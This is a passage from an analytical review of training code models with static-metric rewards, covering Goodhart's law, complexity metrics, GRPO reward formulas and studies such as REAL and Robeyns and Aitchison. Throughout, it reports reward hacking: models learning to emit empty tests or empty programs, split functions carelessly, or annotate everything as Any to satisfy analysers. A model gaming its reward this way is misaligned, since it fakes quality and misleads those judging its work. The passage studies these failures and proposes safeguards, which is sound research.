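Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse mathematically when pursuing an imperfect metric still improves the goal. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. If G and ξ follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, keeping only cases with a metric above a high threshold m gives an expected goal of about

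(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy, and c their covariance. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the metric brings two thirds of a point of real quality. The correlation between metric and goal among the remaining cases shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the metric and the goal. GRPO training depends on the covariance within a task. If that is negative, as in the date example, training for higher scores lowers quality from the start.

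The result is much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. In one of their examples, quality averages 1 and the metric averages 3. Among cases that score above 20, average quality falls to about 0.0025, because nearly all of these scores come from error. Code metrics fit this model only loosely, since many have a best possible value, but worthless programs can reach that value. An empty file, for example, has no branches and no warnings. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewarded for quality alone learned to write empty code.

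Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the metric. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The reward changed people's behavior, since they had not been breeding cobras when the authorities chose the measure. Most programmers in the validation studies were not rewarded for raising a metric, so their data can't show what an agent will do to earn such a reward. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, but warned that this might change as models improved.

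### Splitting one function into four

Suppose a function has eight decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 9. A model moves the decisions into three helper functions, with three in the first, three in the second and two in the third, and leaves a short function that calls the helpers in turn. The helpers score 4, 4 and 3, and the calling function scores 1.

| | One function | Four functions |
|---|---|---|
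| Decisions | 8 | 8 |
| Highest complexity | 9 | 4 |
| Mean complexity | 9 | 3 |
| Total complexity | 9 | 12 |

A reward based on the highest or mean complexity would favour the split, while one based on the total would penalise it. Every function starts at 1, so the total equals the number of decisions plus the number of functions, and splitting a function raises it. The mean is especially easy to manipulate. Adding a fifth function with no decisions lowers it from 3 to 2.6 without changing the other four.

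The same kind of split can lower even total Cognitive Complexity, because code moved into a helper loses the penalty for being nested in the original function. If a model moves the inner loop of total_over into a helper, total Cognitive Complexity falls from 6 to 4, while total cyclomatic complexity rises from 4 to 5.

El Emam and colleagues reviewed research suggesting that programs are easier to understand when a top-level function calls others for smaller parts of the job. A model that splits a function this way should therefore help the reader if each helper has clear inputs and a clear result, and does one job that its name describes. A maintainer who needs to change how the program checks dates can then go to check_date and ignore the rest.

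Splitting a function doesn't help the reader if the model simply cuts it into three pieces called step_one, step_two and step_three that all modify the same variables. The reader has to open every helper and remember what the previous one changed. In interviews that El Emam and colleagues cite, programmers working on object-oriented systems had to trace chains of calls in both directions to understand a single method. Yet this split gets the same complexity scores as one that makes the function easier to understand.

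Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota describe a real example of the same conflict between measures in *Improving Code*. A developer extracted 42 methods from an 834-line method to reduce cyclomatic complexity, but the class's summed complexity rose from 25 to 173. The researchers still thought the change had probably made the code easier to read and reuse, although they didn't test this with readers. Moving existing decisions into 42 new methods can add only 42 points, so the other 106 points of the increase must come from further changes or from how the tool counted.

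### What changes when developers improve code

Developers' own improvements to their code are the closest human equivalent to training a model to write better code. In *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code*, Trautsch, Erbel and colleagues (2021) studied 125,482 commits from 54 Java projects. Two researchers read 2,533 commit messages and labelled each commit as an improvement to the code itself, a bug fix or something else. A language model with 80% accuracy, trained on those labels, classified the rest.

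The researchers then divided the change in each metric by the number of lines changed and compared the groups using Cliff's delta. The delta of 0.39 for complexity means that in random pairs of an improvement and another commit, the improvement has the lower change per line 39 percentage points more often than the other commit does.

| Metric | Improvements, compared with other commits | Bug fixes, compared with other commits |
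|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lower (0.45) | Higher |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Lower (0.39) | Higher |
| Nesting depth | Lower (0.27) | Higher |
| Coupling between objects | Lower (0.19) | Lower (0.06) |
| Minor analyser warnings | Lower (0.19) | Lower (0.05) |
| Critical analyser warnings | Lower (0.05) | Lower (0.03) |
| Share of duplicated code | Not lower | Lower (0.12) |

Trautsch and colleagues concluded that most of the metrics match developers' judgments of what improves code. But some of this match follows from the labelling, because removing code and fixing analyser warnings both counted as improvements. Complexity changed in only 31% of improvements, compared with 51% of all commits. Much of the difference in how complexity changes could therefore arise because improvements often leave it alone while other commits add to it. Even if improvements usually lowered complexity, a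 change could lower complexity without improving the code.

The results for bug fixes raise more serious doubts about rewarding lower complexity. Before a fix, the affected files had a median complexity of 33, against 22 for all commits, which fits the known association between complexity and faults, although the groups overlapped heavily. The fixes then tended to add complexity, and they added more per changed line than other commits, which included new features. The paper doesn't give the size of this difference because its tests were designed to detect decreases. A fix often adds a check for a case the programmer forgot. Complexity can therefore help locate a faulty file and still be higher after the fix, so a reward for lowering it would discourage the fix.

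Pantiuchina and colleagues measured classes before and after 1,282 commits. In each commit message, the developer had stated an aim of improving cohesion, coupling, complexity or readability.

| Developer's aim | Share of modified classes whose metric improved |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | 26% (LCOM), 40% (similarity of wording between methods) |
| Coupling | 16% (CBO), 22% (RFC) |
| Complexity | 13% (summed cyclomatic complexity) |
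| Readability | 28% (Buse and Weimer), 38% (Scalabrino and colleagues) |

In one commit, a developer replaced the unexplained number 0 with a constant named LEFT_ALIGNMENT, and neither readability score changed. The figure for complexity is low partly because complexity was measured as a sum, which rises whenever a developer extracts a method. A commit may also modify classes that weren't the target of the improvement. *Research Question and Findings*, a summary of another study of developers' stated intentions, is more favourable. It reports that CBO and fan-out fell significantly when developers aimed to reduce coupling, and that a normalised version of LCOM also moved in the intended direction.

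Pantiuchina and colleagues acknowledge that some of these metrics may not suit small changes to the same code, because they were designed to compare different pieces of code. GRPO requires comparisons much closer to those between versions of the same code.

### A small penalty or an upper limit

Despite these problems, a developer could still use a weak metric cautiously. If unit tests provide most of the reward, a model gains little by writing an empty or broken program. A small penalty for complexity might then discourage needlessly tangled code, even if the metric is only slightly better than chance within a task. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case supports this argument, since optimizing an imperfect metric can keep improving performance on the goal as long as the metric's errors are well behaved. Yao and colleagues likewise combined their quality check with unit tests.

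GRPO, however, may magnify a penalty that looks small. Suppose four programs have complexities of 4, 6, 9 and 12, and the reward is the share of tests passed minus 0.01 for each point of complexity. The table shows their advantages.

| | Complexity 4 | Complexity 6 | Complexity 9 | Complexity 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pass every test | 1.24 | 0.58 | −0.41 | −1.40 |
| The last program fails every test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 | −1.73 |
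| All pass, penalty only above 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one program fails, complexity barely separates the rewards of the other three, but when all four pass, it accounts for the entire difference in reward, however small the penalty. Penalizing complexity only above a limit avoids this among ordinary programs, because those below the limit receive identical rewards. But the function with eight decisions and its four-function version would also score the same, so the model would have no incentive to split the function.

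Functions above the limit still have the same problems. A model can bring a function's score from 16 to below 15 with a careless split as easily as with a good one, and some parsers need many branches. There is also no good evidence from comparisons of programs written for the same task that a limit reduces faults. Lower scores showed no benefit among the Online Judge programs, although programs that small probably include few extreme cases. The better argument for a limit is that people take longer to read very long, heavily branched functions.

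Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several metrics might make a target more robust, since the metrics' errors could partly cancel out. Lines of code, Halstead volume and cyclomatic complexity are poor candidates for combining, because van der Meulen and Revilla found them very strongly correlated. Warnings about specific faults might add more, since their errors are less likely to depend on the length of the code.

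Any such reward also depends on how thorough the tests are. If they omit the unusual dates in the earlier example, all three date programs pass, and even a tiny penalty gives the highest reward to the one that makes the most mistakes. A limit of 15 would give all three the same reward.

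## What happened when code models were trained on metric rewards

Several research teams have trained code models on rewards based on static metrics or analyser warnings. The models usually learned to score well on the tool used for the reward. It is less clear whether their code became easier to maintain, because most teams either measured quality with that same tool or didn't measure it.

### Early rewards for unit tests

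In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023) trained a version of OpenAI's Codex to write unit tests for C# methods. Their analyser checked each generated test for simple properties, such as whether it contained an assertion (a statement that checks a result), called the method it was meant to test, or repeated an assertion. A test with invalid syntax scored −1, a valid test without the desired property scored 0, and a valid test with it scored 1. To reward several properties at once, the researchers added the scores.

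They then trained a second model to predict these scores and used its predictions as the reward. For training they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a separate model estimates how much reward to expect and training favours answers that beat the estimate. The models wrote tests for methods from 82 open-source projects. In the best model, the share of tests with an assertion rose from 73.4% to 96.4%, and the share that called the right method rose from 72.9% to 93.4%.

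Some runs failed in ways that later teams also saw. In some, the model learned to write empty tests, which satisfy every rule about what a test must not contain. In others, it neglected every property except the rewarded one. The researchers limited both problems by first fine-tuning the model on good examples and by keeping the version that did best across all the properties. Even so, after they rewarded the model for writing comments, the share of its tests with a comment fell from 15.3% to 5.2%.

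The researchers evaluated the tests on the same kinds of properties they had rewarded. They didn't check whether the tests compiled, passed or found bugs. A test that called the right method and then asserted that 1 equals 1 would have met both main criteria.

### A weighted count of findings

Robeyns and Aitchison trained models to write ordinary Python programs in June 2025. Their analysers give every finding a severity, and each severity has a weight: 0.5 for an informational finding, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of the weights, the reward is

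r = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × 1/(1 + W)

The format term checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of Python, and the correctness term is the share of unit tests passed. The quality term has more weight than the correctness term.

Standard benchmark problems were too simple to show much difference in quality, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 200 new ones. Each includes a flawed program to improve, an ideal solution and tests. One of the flawed programs hashes category names for no reason and opens a log file it never closes. Problems like these contain many flaws for the analysers to detect, so the gains may be larger than they would be on ordinary tasks.

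The researchers trained three small models with GRPO, once with the quality term and once without it. The table shows the results on problems held out from training.

| Model | Quality score without the quality term | Quality score with it | Correctness without the quality term | Correctness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
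| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Even one informational finding lowers a program's quality score to 0.67. Qwen's average of 0.878 therefore means at least 63% of its programs had no findings.

OLMo passed far fewer tests after training, although the paper concludes that training did not reduce correctness. Under the reward formula, OLMo's result is still an improvement, because its higher quality score added 0.037 to the average reward and its lower correctness subtracted only 0.026. The paper gives one figure per model, with no range across repeated runs, so some of the drop may be chance. But a model that learned exactly what this reward encourages could also score higher on quality while passing fewer tests.

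Unlike most of the other teams, Robeyns and Aitchison also measured quality independently of the reward. Human annotators compared pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, shown in random order and without knowing which was which, and chose the one they thought was higher quality. They preferred the model trained with the quality term in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 72% to 84%). This is good evidence that Qwen had not just learned to exploit the analysers, but it doesn't cover Llama or OLMo, the model whose correctness fell.

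The annotators judged only how the code looked, not how easily they could understand or change it. The researchers also warn that the published pairs may differ in function and that some may contain bugs. In one pair, the trained model had dropped an unused import, added type annotations and handled an empty list at the start. In another, it computed an MD5 hash of the input and never used it, although the analysers check for both dead code and weak hash algorithms.

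### What the formula encourages

The following figures show how much each part of Robeyns and Aitchison's formula contributes to the reward for different programs. They are calculated from the formula and are not experimental results.

| Program | Format | Correctness | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no findings | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct, one low finding | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
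| Does nothing, no findings | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Correct, one critical finding | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Fails every test, one medium finding | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Correct code scores lower than clean code that does nothing whenever W exceeds 1.5, which takes only one medium finding or two low ones.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard problem. One is an empty program, one is correct but has a medium-severity finding, and two fail every test and have a medium-severity finding each. Their GRPO advantages are 1.17, 0.82, −0.99 and −0.99. Training makes the first two answers more likely, but it reinforces the empty program more strongly than the only correct answer.

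The researchers didn't report that their models learned to write such programs, and two of the three became more correct. One likely reason is that training can only reinforce answers the model produces, and a model asked to improve a program rarely returns an empty one at first. Correct code without findings also earns the highest reward, so training doesn't push a model that can often write it toward programs that earn 0.70. The risk is greatest for a weak model on hard problems, where it rarely writes correct, clean answers.

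The formula also penalises longer programs, because W is a total. Suppose a model averages one low finding per 20 lines, whatever it writes. The table shows the reward for correct programs of different lengths.

| Length | W | Reward if correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lines | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30 lines | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 60 lines | 3 | 0.63 |
| 100 lines | 5 | 0.58 |

All four programs have the same number of findings per line, but training would push the model toward the shortest. At this rate, any correct program longer than 30 lines would score below a program that does nothing.

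Robeyns and Aitchison found that the model trained with the quality term wrote shorter code on average, which they present as a benefit because it takes no more compute to generate. Kadam's review describes another run, by Skopin and Kotelnikov, that also led to shorter completions. A model may write shorter code because it has stopped writing unused imports and variables, or because it has stopped handling unusual inputs.

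### Type checks and empty programs

Yao and colleagues published a method called REAL a month before Robeyns and Aitchison's paper. It detects maintainability problems with MyPy, which reports functions without type annotations and operations on the wrong types, such as dividing text by a number. The researchers also describe checks for unreachable code and for how functions are declared. None of these checks measures length, nesting, duplication or the meaning of names, so "maintainability" here has a much narrower meaning than usual.

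The quality reward is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise. Used alone, it led to the empty programs mentioned earlier, or to programs containing only comments. Kadam reports a similar lesson from PurpCode, a project on secure code generation, where having no code at all counted as secure. The reward that combines the detector with unit tests is

r = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

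A program that doesn't run gets −1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO, using 2,038 algorithmic problems for the maintainability runs, and evaluated them on another 519. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| Model and reward | Passes all tests | No findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
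| 0.5 billion, tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion, quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion, combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7 billion, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion, combined | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

When trained with the quality reward alone, the smallest model satisfied the detector almost perfectly but lost most of its ability to solve problems. The largest lost only 2.5 percentage points on the tests. A stronger model may be able to add the annotations to its usual solution easily, while a weaker one may gain more reward by writing less code.

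The largest model lost no correctness when trained on the combined reward instead of on tests alone. This is encouraging, but annotations are an unusually easy case because adding them rarely changes what a program does. Lowering complexity or coupling requires reorganising the program, which gives a model many more chances to break something.

In the security runs, training on functional tests alone made the code much less secure. One dataset asks for database queries that resist SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into an ordinary input field. The share of the largest model's programs with no detected flaw fell from 88% before training to 6% after training on tests alone. Pasting a user's text straight into a query passes those tests as well as the safe method does, so the reward didn't favor the safe method. With the combined reward, none of the model's programs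 had a detected flaw, and 86% passed the tests, compared with 87% after training on tests alone.

The evaluation's main weakness is that it measured quality with the same detector that supplied the reward. A model could satisfy the check for missing annotations by labelling every value as Any, which makes MyPy accept any type and gives a reader no useful information. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

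The same problem affects a comparison between training with the detector and training with security tests that run the code. On one security dataset, the largest model produced code without detected flaws in 83% of cases when trained with the detector and 47% when trained with security tests. But only the detector-trained version had trained on the tool that decided the result. That version also passed more functional tests, 76% against 63%, which is better evidence because both versions had trained on functional tests.

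### Pylint as a substitute for tests

In two 2026 projects, researchers used linters mainly to make models better at solving problems. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which start with a fully masked program and fill it in over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. On hard problems, nearly all the models' attempts failed the tests. With GRPO, a model learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing if all ten answers get zero. Pylint's score still varies between failed programs, so the model can learn from it.

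*On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) gives the formula for that score:

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring findings + style findings) / statements

Ouyang and colleagues counted negative scores as zero and divided the score by 10 to get a reward between 0 and 1. They calculated it only for programs that Python could parse. The table shows the percentage of problems that DiffuCoder solved after training with different rewards. A problem counts as solved only if all three sampled solutions pass every test.

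| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| The answer contains code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| The code parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |

For DiffuCoder, training on Pylint alone beat training on tests on all three benchmarks, with a gain of 13.2 points on HumanEval. A reward that checked only whether the answer contained any code (second row) produced a gain of 11.3 points, so most of the improvement on HumanEval didn't require Pylint. The comparison also leaves out DiffuCoder's results before this training. For Dream-Coder, Pylint's advantage over tests was at most 1.8 points, and there was none on MBPP.

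These benchmarks are independent of the Pylint reward, which makes the results more trustworthy than a higher Pylint score would be. But they measure only correctness, so the study doesn't show whether the code also became easier to read or change. Avoiding Pylint errors plausibly helps a model pass tests, because some of them, such as an undefined name, would make a program crash.

Combining rewards didn't reliably help. When Ouyang and colleagues added the format, parsing and Pylint rewards to the test reward, DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score fell from 14.9 to 10.8. Pylint probably wasn't responsible, because the same combination without it scored 10.7. The total reward rose during training mostly because the model quickly learned the easy parts, while its test results barely improved, a pattern the researchers call reward dominance.

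### Ruff findings assigned to tokens

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) gave the linter Ruff a much smaller role. In its reward, unit tests have a weight of 0.7, while Ruff's findings, valid syntax and similarity to a reference solution's data flow have a weight of 0.1 each.

The method also penalizes the lines where problems are found. If Ruff reports an unused import on line 1, the penalty applies only to the tokens on that line. The test result still applies to the whole program, because a failed test doesn't identify the line at fault.

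The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 5,000 examples. The share of problems it solved rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more thorough tests. They didn't train a version without the reward term from the linter, Ruff, so its contribution is unknown and may be close to zero. They also didn't measure code quality. They left two things to future work, addressing length bias in the rewards and running the experiments needed to establish whether assigning rewards to tokens helps.

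### Metrics the model can't change

A model can't game a metric computed from code it didn't write. Shi and colleagues used metrics this way when they trained a model to write unit tests for existing programs, which were included in the prompt. They estimated each program's difficulty, D, on a scale from 0 to 1, using Halstead difficulty and the Maintainability Index. The reward is the coverage score (at most 1) times 1 + D for a passing test, −2 + D for a test that expects the wrong output, and −2 for a test that crashes.

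Adding the difficulty estimate, D, raised the share of generated tests that passed from 71.4% to 83.7% on MBPP+. This result is independent of the metrics because it comes from running the tests. But the reward formula makes it doubtful that the metrics caused the gain. A passing test with full coverage earns 1 + D and a wrong one earns −2 + D, so the gap is always 3. All the answers in a GRPO group also share the same D, so it changes only the relative weight of partial coverage and crashes.

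The gap in the simpler reward was 2.5, so the new formula also penalised wrong tests more heavily, for both easy and hard programs. Training with the same D for every program would show whether the metrics themselves helped. A version based on line count would be another useful comparison, because the Maintainability Index depends heavily on length.

### Keeping correctness ahead of quality

Adding a correctness term to the reward doesn't guarantee that correct programs score highest, and Kadam warns in a review that models can still produce degenerate code. How the terms are combined makes a large difference. The next table compares three ways to combine them, all using the quality score 1/(1 + W). The weighted sum is Robeyns and Aitchison's formula. The product multiplies quality by the share of tests passed. The gate bases half the reward on the share of tests passed, and adds the other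 half, based on quality, only if the program passes them all.

| Program | Weighted sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, no findings | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes half the tests, no findings | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Passes all tests, one medium finding | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Passes all tests, no findings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The product gives an empty program a reward of zero, but it still ranks a clean program that fails half the tests above a correct one with a single medium finding. Only the gate ranks both correct programs above the others. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, a published method of this kind that rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only when the resulting code works. The same rule would suit a code metric.

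A weighted sum can provide the same guarantee if the weight on quality is small enough. Failing one of n tests lowers the reward by the test weight divided by n, so the quality weight must be smaller than that. With ten tests and a test weight of 0.7, the quality weight must be below 0.07. If it were 0.1, a perfectly clean program that fails one test could still beat a correct program with many findings, unless the reward for passing tests is all or nothing.

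Gating the quality score on passing tests has two drawbacks. First, the score has no effect when no answer passes, which is when Ouyang and colleagues found Pylint most useful. A developer could penalize basic errors such as undefined names from the start, and add rules about structure only after the tests pass. Second, the model can still game the metric with programs that pass. It can split functions carelessly or add empty comments if the metric rewards doing so.

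Yao and colleagues' pass-or-fail quality score avoids some of the problems of a weighted count, because a model can't gain by trading one serious finding for several minor ones. But removing nine findings out of ten doesn't raise the score, and a single missing annotation lowers it as much as a program full of type errors. If the two terms have equal weight, a correct program with one missing annotation scores 0.5, the same as an empty program that runs. A pass-or-fail score can also penalise longer programs. If each line has an independent 2% chance of a finding, a 20-line program has a 67% chance of being clean and a 100-line program has a 13% chance.

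### Correcting for length

Dividing findings by statements, as Pylint does, replaces the bias against long programs with a bias against short ones. total_over, the function that adds up large numbers in a table, has seven statements. If Pylint reports only that the file and the function lack documentation, it scores 7.1 out of 10. A 40-statement program with the same two findings scores 9.5. A model could raise the score of total_over to 8.6 by spreading the same calculation over 14 statements, without fixing either finding.

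A fairer correction would estimate how many findings a program of a given length usually has, and reward the model when its program has fewer. Studies of defects control for size on the same principle. The estimate would have to come from programs written for similar tasks, and developers would need to update it as training changed how the model wrote. None of the runs described here did this.

GRPO can also affect length. The version that Robeyns and Aitchison used divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. An answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.0025 if it has 400, so training discourages long bad answers less strongly. Kadam cites work that found this bias makes responses longer, especially incorrect ones. A reward based on the number of findings has the opposite effect on length, and which effect is stronger may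 depend on the model and the task. A team that reports a change in length should therefore compare it with a run with the same settings but no quality term, as Robeyns and Aitchison did.

### Testing quality without the rewarded tool

A higher score from the analyser that supplied the reward shows that training worked, but not that the code improved. Among the runs that scored a model's own code, only Robeyns and Aitchison's also measured quality separately, and for only one model. Kadam compared training-time techniques with generating several answers and keeping the best, at equal computing budgets. The training-time techniques did better only on the issue counts from their own analysers.

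Checking the code with a second analyser would be easy, but many linters share the same rules, so a model that learned to satisfy one could also satisfy another. Asking a different model or a person to add a feature to the finished program would be more informative. MaintainBench already includes such changes, along with tests for the new behaviour. A team could train two models, one with the quality term and one without, and compare how often the later changes succeed and how much code they touch. If the analyser's score rises but the later changes are no easier, the reward has probably changed only what the analyser counts.

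Most of these runs used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger ones. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models can satisfy a simple detector without losing much correctness. Stronger models may also be better at finding loopholes that small ones never try, such as annotating everything as Any.

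## Metrics as judges, rankers and feedback during revision

Using a static metric to score benchmark answers, choose among several answers or guide a revision doesn't change the model's weights. A flaw in the metric can distort a ranking or make a program worse, but it doesn't change how the model writes the next program.

The uses still differ in how far they let a model exploit a flaw in the metric. A benchmark score has no effect on the programs it measures. For best-of-n, suppose the metric ranks empty programs highest and one in every 10,000 of the model's answers is empty. Best-of-n can return an empty program only if one of the n answers is empty, which happens at most n times in 10,000, or 16 times for best-of-16. Reinforcement learning on the same metric could push the rate towards 100%. A revision loop falls in between, because the model receives the warnings and can edit the program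 to remove them.

### Scoring models in a benchmark

A benchmark can compare models on code quality by running an analyser on their programs and counting the findings. The count depends heavily on the tool. Kadam's 2026 review cites a study in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs as insecure, while another security analyser, CodeQL, flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same code. The reported share of a model's programs that are insecure therefore means little unless the tool is named.

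The benchmark's designers also have to decide what to do with programs that fail their tests. If they score every program, a model can do well by writing short code that doesn't work. In one study that Kadam cites, effectively empty output got a Maintainability Index of 100% and no code smells. If they score only correct programs, a weak model may solve mostly easy problems, which have short, simple solutions, and its code may look cleaner than a stronger model's. Comparing two models only on problems that both solved avoids this, but leaves fewer problems, and easier ones.

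Kadam tested thirteen current models on programming contests held after their training data ended. Models that solved a larger share of the problems tended to have fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (correlation −0.96), so counting issues ranks these models in almost the same order as running tests does. But the count may not be able to choose between two programs for the same task. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, structure and correctness were almost uncorrelated.

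### A revision loop with Bandit and Pylint

In an early loop, *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), researchers ran Bandit on a generated Python function and passed its report back to the model, which then proposed fixes. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, added Pylint and a test gate, which rejects revisions that break a working program. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the earlier project's 470 tasks. The loop works as follows:

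1. GPT-4o writes a program for the task.
2. Bandit and Pylint check it. A security finding gets a weight of 30, 20 or 10, depending on its severity, and every Pylint finding gets 3.
3. The loop selects a few findings, favouring those with high weights, and inserts a description of each next to the line it concerns.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the program. If the current version fails its tests, the prompt also includes the error details.
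5. The loop runs the tests and both analysers on the new version, and keeps it if its fitness is at least as high as the old version's.
6. The process repeats up to ten times.

Fitness is minus the sum of the weights if the program passes every test, and minus infinity if it fails any. If both versions fail, the loop keeps the one with the lower sum.

One task is to count the rows in a SQLite table. GPT-4o's first version pasted the table's name into the query, which Bandit reported as a possible injection risk. Pylint reported that the file had no description and that a variable was named `e`. If Bandit rates the risk as medium, the weights of these findings add up to 26. GPT-4o's revision passed the table's name as a parameter instead, and it no longer triggered the security and naming findings, which are worth 23 of those points. But SQLite accepts parameters only for values, not table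 names, so the new query fails every time, and the function catches the error and returns nothing.

Any test that runs the query on a real table would catch this mistake, so the gate would protect a program that worked before. It would not protect a program that was already failing, perhaps for an unrelated reason, because the loop then keeps whichever version has fewer findings. About 63% of GPT-4o's first versions failed their tests.

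The table shows the results when the loop selected five findings per round.

| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one security finding (Bandit) | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| At least one style finding (Pylint) | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| At least one warning (Pylint) | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| At least one refactoring finding (Pylint) | 13.1% | 1.3% |
| At least one error (Pylint) | 20.6% | 13.6% |
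| Passes all tests | 37.2% | 47.5% |

GPT-4o was best at mechanical fixes, resolving every unused import and between 83% and 89% of missing descriptions. It was less successful with errors. Many of the remaining errors involved libraries that Pylint couldn't import, possibly only because they weren't installed on the machine. Many programs stopped improving by the third or fourth round, and about 5% of revisions introduced a new security finding.

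The rise in the pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tests decided which revisions to keep and measured the result. A program that passed could never be replaced by one that failed, so the pass rate could not fall. The feedback to GPT-4o also included the test errors, which may have helped it more than the analysers did. Bandit and Pylint likewise guided the revisions and measured their quality. Another problem is that the weights count a Pylint error, which often means that a program will crash, no more than a line that is too long.

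A revision loop can also make code worse in ways that no rule detects. Kadam describes an experiment in which adding a static-analysis gate to the loop raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. Revisions sometimes deleted defensive checks, and an analyser that looks for dangerous code may not detect that a safeguard has been removed.

### Giving every technique the same number of calls

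A ten-round loop calls the model up to eleven times, so comparing its result with a single answer is unfair. Suppose an analyser finds nothing wrong with 20% of a model's programs. Drawing eleven independent answers and keeping the cleanest would raise that share to 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%, without any feedback. Kadam attributes much of the gain in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* to sampling several fixes.

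Kadam's review covers 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. The techniques improved the quality they targeted in 76% of the results, but only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the target and correctness. Among the results that reported an improvement, 29% didn't report the effect on correctness, and in another 25% correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower. Few studies gave their baseline the same number of model calls as the technique being tested.

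Kadam then compared ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. In the main comparison, each technique had four calls per task. The reference was best-of-4, which discards answers that fail the example tests in the prompt, then keeps the remaining answer with the lowest weighted total of findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety (a tool that checks for insecure packages). The analyser loop followed Blyth and colleagues' design, with at most three findings per round.

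The table shows some results for the larger Gemma model. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, with a correction for length. The last column comes from CWEval, a benchmark that runs tests of both function and security.

| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive Complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 49.5% |
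| Instruction to write good code | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 | 58.9% |
| Model critiques its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 | 48.0% |
| Separate reviewer model | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 | 48.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 55.4% |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 56.3% |
| GRPO training, then best-of-4 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 56.2% |

The loop and the trained model had far fewer issues than best-of-4, but they didn't clearly beat it on any other measure in the table. The margins of error for comparisons with best-of-4 are about 0.9 for complexity, 0.11 for the judge's score and 7 percentage points for the security tests. The pattern was similar on the other models. The judge rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-4's on all four, but still above a single answer on three.

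On HumanEval+, an older benchmark, the loop's programs also passed the hidden tests 5 to 10 percentage points less often than single answers did for three of the four models, even though the loop kept only revisions that passed the example tests. On the recent contests, no technique differed clearly from a single answer in correctness. The older problems may have been in the models' training data, or the models may already have scored so close to 100% on them that their scores could only fall.

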